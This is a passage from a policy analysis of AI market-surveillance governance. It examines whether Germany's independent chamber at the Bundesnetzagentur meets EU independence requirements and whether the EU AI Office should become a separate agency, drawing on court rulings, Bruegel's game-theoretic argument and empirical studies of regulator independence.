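The division also weakens the argument from consistency. The government estimated in the bill that the law would cost public administration about €49 million a year, including €33 million for the Länder and municipalities. The Bundesrat asked for a clause letting a Land transfer its supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur by treaty. The government promised to consider this, but the final act has no such clause.

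### Inside the independent chamber

The chamber for the sensitive uses is often called UKIM, short for *Unabhängige KI-Marktüberwachungskammer* (independent AI market surveillance chamber). Its members are the Bundesnetzagentur's president, who chairs it, and the two vice presidents. They decide by simple majority, and the president's vote breaks a tie. The three are Klaus Müller, Barbie Kornelia Haller and Daniela Brönstrup, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *President and Vice Presidents*.

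The government modelled the chamber on the ruling chambers that already decide certain cases at the agency. It had considered making the whole agency or one department independent, but thought a chamber was the best balance between the legal requirements and what was practical. The chamber is responsible for the entire procedure, not just the final decision, and can open a case itself.

Under § 4(5), the chamber does not review whether the police met the legal conditions for using remote biometric identification in a particular case, because the courts do that. It can check that the police documented the use, but not whether the investigation was lawful. The act also rules out fines against public bodies.

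The government told the Bundestag that the chamber meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the Law Enforcement Directive, but the chamber's design is harder to reconcile with some of those conditions than with others.

Article 41 requires an independent public authority, but the chamber is part of an agency, not a separate authority. The government replied that the German word *Behörde* should be read broadly, like "authority" in the English text, and that a body may sit inside an existing institution as long as nobody can supervise or instruct it. The 2012 ruling against Austria gives this some support, since the Court allowed a data protection authority to come under a ministry for budgetary purposes. The ruling also shows that what a body is called matters less than the ties between the two bodies.

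**Freedom from instructions and influence (Article 42).** Section 4(3) of the act requires the chamber to act with complete independence, free of direct and indirect outside influence. It also forbids the chamber to seek or take instructions, so a ministry cannot tell it how to decide. But the Austrian case showed that such a ban does not prevent "prior compliance", in which an authority adjusts its decisions to what it expects its overseers to want.

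The chamber's members have this problem because they hold two roles. As heads of the Bundesnetzagentur, they answer to the digital ministry for the agency's ordinary AI supervision. They might have to accept the ministry's view on a hiring tool and then decide on a federal police system without regard to the government. Nothing in the act separates the two relationships. They are still better protected than the Austrian official because they serve fixed terms. They may still hope to be reappointed, but the Court has tolerated that for data protection supervisors.

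The act also gives ministries a chance to comment. Before acting against a public body, a market surveillance authority must inform whoever supervises that body and give them reasonable time to respond. It may skip this step in an emergency, but not when the body is a law enforcement authority. So if the chamber wants to stop the federal police from using a dangerous system, it must first hear the interior ministry, however urgent the case. This is much narrower than the Austrian Chancellor's unlimited right to information, and hearing an affected party is normal administrative practice. Still, it gives the government a chance to apply pressure before each decision on law enforcement, where its interests are strongest.

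Article 42 of the directive requires an authority to choose its own staff, who answer only to its members. The chamber borrows employees from the Bundesnetzagentur, and § 4(2) places them under the exclusive direction of the chamber's members while they work there. This solves most of the Austrian problem, because the staff come from a network regulator rather than a ministry the chamber supervises.

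A different conflict could arise from § 12, which lets the agency advise public bodies on whether a system counts as high-risk. The responsible ministry must agree to cover the cost and the staff posts. The interior ministry could therefore pay the Bundesnetzagentur for advice on a police system that the agency's leaders later have to assess as members of the chamber. The agency must publish the main reasons for its advice, which reduces but does not remove the risk that it gives the answer the ministry wants.

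**A separate budget (Article 42).** The chamber uses the Bundesnetzagentur's money and equipment, and the act does not give it a budget of its own. The government planned to fund the agency's additional AI work from the digital ministry's section of the federal budget. The Court did not require a separate budget in 2012, but the 2016 directive does. Germany could argue that the agency's budget is enough, but that would mean treating the whole agency as the authority, when only the chamber is completely independent.

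**Appointment, qualifications and dismissal (Articles 43 and 44).** The Federal President appoints the agency's leaders, and the directive allows appointment by a head of state. It also requires members to have the necessary experience, "in particular in the area of the protection of personal data". Heads of a network regulator seldom have that background. Brönstrup, for example, spent 20 years at the economy ministry and led its department for digital and innovation policy before joining the agency, according to the Bundesnetzagentur. A ministerial career does not disqualify anyone, and one could adapt the requirement to AI, but a body chosen for its knowledge of data protection would meet the current one more easily.

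The KI-MIG has no rules on terms of office or dismissal. For appointments, terms, reappointment and incompatible activities, the government referred to the statute governing the Bundesnetzagentur's leadership. The government did not mention dismissal, which Article 43 allows only on narrow grounds. The members' protection therefore depends on a law written for the heads of a regulator, which parliament could change for reasons unrelated to AI.

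The chamber has a strong ban on instructions but weaker institutional protection. The budget is the clearest gap in the text, though the double role is more dangerous in practice. Making all of the agency's AI work fully independent would have removed the double role, but it would also have ended the ministerial control that Germany wanted to keep for ordinary systems.

### Objections and the government's reply

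On 27 March 2026, the Bundesrat asked the government to consider involving the data protection authorities in the chamber, so that Germany would comply with EU law and avoid infringement proceedings. It argued that a chamber made up of Bundesnetzagentur members might not satisfy Articles 41 to 44, and that the Act does not let member states depart from Article 74(8).

The Bundesrat wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to supervise AI in products as well, and its proposed treaty clause would have allowed the Länder to transfer supervision of sensitive uses to the chamber. Because the Bundesrat was willing to expand the agency's role, its doubts deserve more weight than those of a body that wanted the role for itself.

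According to the Bundestag paper, the government answered in three sentences that it had already examined the question thoroughly, that the solution did not breach EU law, and that the completely independent chamber met the directive's requirements. The government did not discuss the budget, the staff or the members' double role.

The Bundestag's committee on digital affairs left § 4 unchanged in June. According to its report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the governing CDU/CSU and SPD voted for the amended bill, the AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained.

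The German data protection authorities protested in 2025 against being left out. Article 74(8) gives them a good argument, because it names data protection authorities as one of the two options and requires any alternative to match their independence. They also remain responsible for personal data in police systems under the Law Enforcement Directive. A federal police force that uses face recognition will therefore have two supervisors, the chamber for the AI system and the Federal Commissioner for the data. The government wanted to avoid unclear responsibilities by keeping AI supervision in one agency, but for these uses it has created a new boundary between authorities. To manage this, the KI-MIG requires market surveillance authorities to involve data protection authorities whenever their responsibilities are affected.

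If the Commission brought a case, it would probably not need to prove that a minister had influenced the chamber. In 2010 the Court held that the legal possibility of influence was enough, and Article 74(8) imports the same standard. Germany's best defence would be that § 4(3) prohibits such influence. The Commission could best reply by citing the Austrian judgment, in which the Court found that a similar ban was not enough to make the authority completely independent.

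Experience will not resolve the question soon. The committee added a requirement that the government evaluate the new structure within 18 months of the act's entry into force, by the end of January 2028. The rules for the sensitive uses apply only from 2 December 2027, so the first evaluation will cover less than two months of their enforcement. A further evaluation is due within three years of entry into force. The criteria for it in the Bundesgesetzblatt include low bureaucracy, friendliness to innovation and effectiveness, but not the chamber's independence. The chamber's annual reports to parliament, the first due by 31 March 2027, may reveal more.

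Germany may also change its data protection authorities. In their 2025 coalition agreement, the CDU/CSU and SPD aim to bring data protection supervision of the private sector, so far mainly a matter for the Länder, under the Federal Commissioner. This would weaken the argument that these authorities are too fragmented to supervise AI, particularly for systems that private companies use, such as hiring tools. It would change less for the police, because the plan concerns the private sector. For the sensitive uses, the government rejected the Federal Commissioner even though it was already a single authority. The government would still have its arguments about product expertise and scarce specialists, but neither requires a ministry to keep control.

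## Whether the AI Office should leave the European Commission

Germany's chamber at least has a statutory ban on instructions. The AI Office has no such protection from its superiors in the Commission, because it is not a legally separate body. The *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024) placed it inside the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the department for digital policy. The Office works under that department's annual management plan and draws its officials from the department's existing staff. The decision also requires the Office, in addition to its enforcement work, to support the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's competitiveness.

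The AI Act kept this arrangement. Under the definition quoted in the Act's *Article 75*, every reference to the AI Office means the Commission. *Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models. The Commission must entrust the work to the Office, but "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission". The Commission therefore legally decides on any fine, even if the Office does all the work on it, and can reorganise the Office as it sees fit.

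### Powers, staff and first steps

Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to compel developers of general-purpose models to cooperate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that it can demand technical documentation and summaries of training data. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code and help from independent experts. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk or, in an extreme case, to withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

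The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, moved some supervision from national authorities to the EU. In the amended text, which the European Commission's *Article 75* reproduces, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer or a company in the same group. It also supervises AI built into the very large online platforms and search engines that fall under the Digital Services Act. National authorities still supervise some systems in the first category, including those for critical infrastructure, the courts and regulated products.

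This changes who supervises the hiring tool from the earlier example. If a model developer builds the tool on its own model, the AI Office supervises that developer, while the Bundesnetzagentur still supervises the supermarket chain that uses the tool. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects the developer of breaking the rules, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

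For these systems, the Office can enter and seal business premises, order access to a system, make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties. The regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, entitles the Office to "adequate resources" subject to the normal budgetary procedure, so it does not guarantee a set number of staff or a separate budget.

The Office's most obvious weakness is its lack of resources. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office still started quickly. It sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).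 By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

### Whether the 2010 judgment binds the Office

The judgment rests on data protection law, so it does not bind the AI Office. The Office enforces other rules, such as the duties to document a model, respect copyright and reduce systemic risks.

The Commission already has a guarantee against the influence that worried the Court in 2010. Article 17(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires it to be "completely independent" and forbids its members to seek or take instructions from any government. A German Land government could legally replace a data protection authority's decision, a power that no government has over the Commission's decisions.

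The analogy with the judgment therefore has to concern influence from inside the Commission. The commissioners who would approve a fine under the AI Act also make trade and industrial policy. For example, Uuk's newsletter reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, promised both to keep enforcing EU rules and to seek an international agreement on AI security despite US resistance. An official preparing a case against an American developer might guess that a fine would complicate talks on that agreement, and settle for a mild warning. This would be "prior compliance" even though no government had given an instruction.

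The analogy has some force, since the Court refused in 2010 to treat a ministry's influence as harmless just because it came from within the same administration. But the directive required a completely independent supervisor, whereas the AI Act gives the power to the Commission itself and requires no independent body beneath it. Critics can therefore use the Court's reasoning to argue for changing the AI Act, but not to show that it is unlawful.

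The doctrine comes closest to applying to the AI Office where the Office's new powers overlap with Article 74(8), which covers AI in policing, migration, justice and elections. The 2026 exceptions to those powers cover systems that police and border authorities provide themselves, but do not clearly cover a system that a model developer builds and sells to the police, or one designed to influence voters. On a literal reading, the AI Office supervises the developer in those cases, even though the Act requires the national body that would otherwise do so to be completely independent. A court could avoid this result by treating Article 74(8) as the more specific rule, but the text does not make clear which rule prevails.

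Most of the argument for a more independent EU supervisor does not rely on the Court's 2010 judgment. CAIDP Europe invokes the Court's case law, but applies it to national authorities. The EDPB and EDPS's *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) called for "completely independent" AI supervisors and for a European AI body free of political influence. Its chapter on governance does not cite the judgment, and relies on the Charter and the Treaty only for the rules on biometric identification, which protect personal data.

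That opinion came before the AI Office existed. It criticized the planned European AI Board, which the Commission would have chaired and whose rules of procedure it could have vetoed. But the two data protection bodies also wrote that requiring data protection authorities to report to the Commission on their AI work seemed incompatible with those authorities' independence. They evidently saw the Commission as a possible source of outside influence, even though the Treaty requires the Commission itself to be independent.

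Their comments on the 2026 reform were narrower. In a press release, EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked for a clear limit in the operative text to keep the AI Office from overlapping with the EDPS's independent supervision of the EU institutions. The legislature put the limit in recital 31 instead, and Article 75(1) does not list the institutions' systems among its exceptions. The EDPS can still rely on Article 74(9), which makes it the institutions' supervisor.

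### The case for a separate enforcer

Kai Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, and the analyst Maria Koomen make the political case for separation in *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (2026). They argue that the Commission writes, enforces and evaluates digital laws while negotiating trade and security with the governments whose companies it polices. They say that the Commission hesitated over decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 because of US tariff threats, and that in early 2026 President Ursula von der Leyen personally directed the delay of a fine against Google that the competition department had already prepared.

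The Google example is the more relevant one for the AI Office, because a political superior held back a specialist department that had finished its work. But it comes from competition law, and neither example shows that anyone has blocked a case under the AI Act, whose rules on models had been enforceable for only six weeks when the article appeared.

Zenner and Koomen propose two steps. The first, in 2027, would be to create a forum of existing EU-level bodies for data protection, platforms, AI, cybersecurity and related fields, modelled on a British one. The EDPS has offered to provide the secretariat, and the Commission would chair the forum without a vote. They concede that the forum would have no binding authority and could not neutralise geopolitical pressure, but they want it to build the trust and shared methods that a stronger body would need.

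In the second step, during the EU's 2028–2034 budget period, the EU would turn the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), which runs funding programmes for the Commission, into an agency that could investigate and fine very large online services and developers of general-purpose models. One reason given for choosing HaDEA is that nobody has much interest in defending it in its present form. That may make the change easier to negotiate. But an executive agency works on the Commission's behalf, so the new body would gain independence only if the legislature also rewrote its legal basis.

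The economic think tank Bruegel agrees with much of this diagnosis but reaches a different conclusion about AI. Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) adds that political pressure can also produce too much enforcement, if the Commission uses vague rules to penalise foreign competitors. Bruegel found no evidence that the Commission had enforced the EU's digital laws incorrectly, but noted that inaction is hard to prove because outsiders seldom know which cases the Commission decided not to open.

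### A trade threat in numbers

Bruegel uses a simple game to show how an independent agency could weaken a trade threat. The EU chooses whether to enforce its rules against a US company, and the US chooses whether to impose a tariff. Bruegel assumes that the EU gains more from enforcement than the US loses, and that a trade war would harm the EU more than enforcement would benefit it.

Those conditions hold if, for example, the EU gains 3 from enforcement and the US loses 2, while in a trade war the EU loses 5 and the US loses 4.

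| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU −2, US −6 | EU 3, US −2 |
| EU does not enforce | EU −5, US −4 | EU 0, US 0 |

Without threats, the EU does better by enforcing, whether the US imposes a tariff (−2 instead of −5) or not (3 instead of 0). The US does better without a tariff, whether or not the EU enforces. The EU therefore enforces and the US imposes no tariff, which gives the EU 3 and the US −2.

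If the US credibly commits to imposing a tariff if and only if the EU enforces, the EU gets −2 by enforcing and 0 by yielding, so a Commission that is free to yield will yield. The threat improves the US result from −2 to 0 without the US ever having to impose the tariff.

If an independent agency has to enforce the rules, the bottom row of the table no longer applies. A tariff would then lower the US payoff from −2 to −6 without stopping the enforcement, so the US has nothing to gain from retaliating. Bruegel compares this with a US threat against the United Kingdom in January 2026, after the regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation into the social network X. The British government does not control Ofcom's investigations, so Bruegel considered the threat empty.

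The result depends heavily on how the US behaves. If it retaliates anyway, the EU ends up with −2, worse than the 0 it would have got by yielding. Independence then leaves the EU better off only if the US stops retaliating soon enough. With these numbers, the EU loses 2 in a round with tariffs and gains 3 in the next round without them. Bruegel expects retaliation to become untenable over time, but it also describes recent US tariffs on cars from Canada and Mexico as self-defeating. A government that values tariffs for their popularity at home, or as a warning to other countries, may not count them as a loss.

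A threat also has to be believable. If the EU thinks the US will retaliate with probability *p*, enforcement is worth 3 − 5*p* on average, so the EU should yield only if *p* is above 60%. Officials who overestimate the danger could give way to a bluff.

The game also assumes that an independent agency would enforce the law. A real agency can choose its cases and may avoid the most controversial ones. The US could also threaten the institutions that make the law instead of the agency that enforces it. The Commission would still propose legislation, and Parliament and the Council could still weaken the AI Act, which they have already amended once, before many of its rules applied.

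### Whether independence improves enforcement

Evidence from existing regulators moderately supports the agency proposals. As Bruegel reports, Koop and Hanretty (2018) studied competition authorities in 30 OECD countries and found that those with more formal independence had a better reputation for the quality of their enforcement. Larger authorities also had better reputations, which matters for the thinly staffed AI Office.

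Other research suggests that legal independence is not enough. Ma (2010) found that real independence improved antitrust and merger enforcement, but found no such effect where authorities were independent only on paper and governments kept some political control. Guidi (2015) confirmed this. These findings are compatible with Koop and Hanretty's if legal independence usually, but not always, leads to real independence.

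Applying these results to the AI Office requires some caution. An authority with a good reputation may still make wrong decisions, and countries with independent authorities may also have better courts and civil services. The studies also compare national competition authorities, while the AI Office is a supranational regulator within an institution that is already independent of governments. Bruegel acknowledges that the empirical evidence is limited, but its conclusion that delegation would "greatly improve" enforcement is still stronger than that evidence justifies.

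Data protection suggests more directly that independence does not guarantee enforcement. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises most of the large American platforms and has the complete independence that the GDPR requires, but Zenner and Koomen report that it dismisses 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision and has never completed an inquiry into Google. These figures come from the privacy group noyb and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which both campaign for stricter enforcement. Some complaints that end without a formal decision may have been settled, so the percentage probably overstates the inaction.

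The number of fines also varies widely. In 2024 the German, Spanish and Italian authorities issued 416, 281 and 140 fines, while a dozen member states issued fewer than ten each. Countries differ in size, and the number of fines is a poor measure of their quality, but all these authorities work under the same standard of independence. That standard prevents a minister from stopping a case, but an authority also needs staff and determination to open one, which the standard does not provide. An EU agency might not share a host country's interest in keeping large companies, but it would need far more people than the AI Office has now.

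### The case for waiting

Bruegel recommended an independent agency for the Digital Services Act but not yet for the AI Act, partly because the AI rules were still changing. The Commission's 2021 draft had no provisions on general-purpose models, and the legislature added them hurriedly after ChatGPT's release. In November 2025, before the Act fully applied, the Commission proposed changes to it. Bruegel argued that the people who enforce a new law should stay close to those who revise it, and that the Commission's proposals would get worse if its AI experts left for an agency.

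This argument has become somewhat weaker since March 2026, because the reform is now law and the rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on schedule. But the technology is still changing fast, and losing the Office's expertise would hurt the Commission. An agency could lend staff to help the Commission draft legislation, but the Commission would then depend on outside advice on a subject it now handles itself.

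The 2026 regulation also creates a problem for Bruegel's plan to move only the Digital Services Act to an agency. The legislature gave the AI Office responsibility for AI in very large platforms so that the Commission could enforce the AI Act and the Digital Services Act coherently. If only the Digital Services Act moved, two bodies would again supervise the same platform's chatbot.

The legal obstacle to an AI agency is the Meroni doctrine, from a 1958 judgment about the European Coal and Steel Community. The Court held that the Community's executive could delegate only clearly defined powers to outside bodies, under close supervision, but not broad policy choices. The Court relaxed this limit in 2014, in a case about the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to restrict short selling. Bruegel reads the ruling as allowing an agency some discretion if objective criteria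 and specific conditions limit its decisions and courts can review them. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), created in 2024, can supervise financial groups directly and fine them.

Zenner and Koomen treat Meroni as a serious obstacle to a powerful digital agency, but it looks manageable for much of the AI Office's work. Legislation can closely define the tasks of requesting documents, testing models and fining a company for a proven breach. It is harder to define in advance which models pose a systemic risk and whether a developer has done enough to reduce it. The Act presumes such a risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but the Commission can also designate other models. The legislature could leave designation with the Commission and transfer the rest, as Bruegel suggests for platforms, but a foreign government could still pressure the Commission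 over which models to designate.

The Act already requires the Commission to review these questions. Under Article 112, the Commission must report by 2 August 2028 on how the AI Office is working and whether the Office needs more powers and resources. By 2 August 2029, it must also report on the structure of enforcement and whether an EU agency is needed, and it must return to that question by August 2031. The Commission will therefore assess whether it should lose its own powers, although it must take the views of Parliament and the Council into account.

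Waiting for the 2029 report would cause a long delay. AMLA expects to become fully operational about four years after its creation. If the Commission proposed an AI agency in August 2029 and the legislature took only a year to approve it, an agency that developed at the same pace would be fully operational in 2034.
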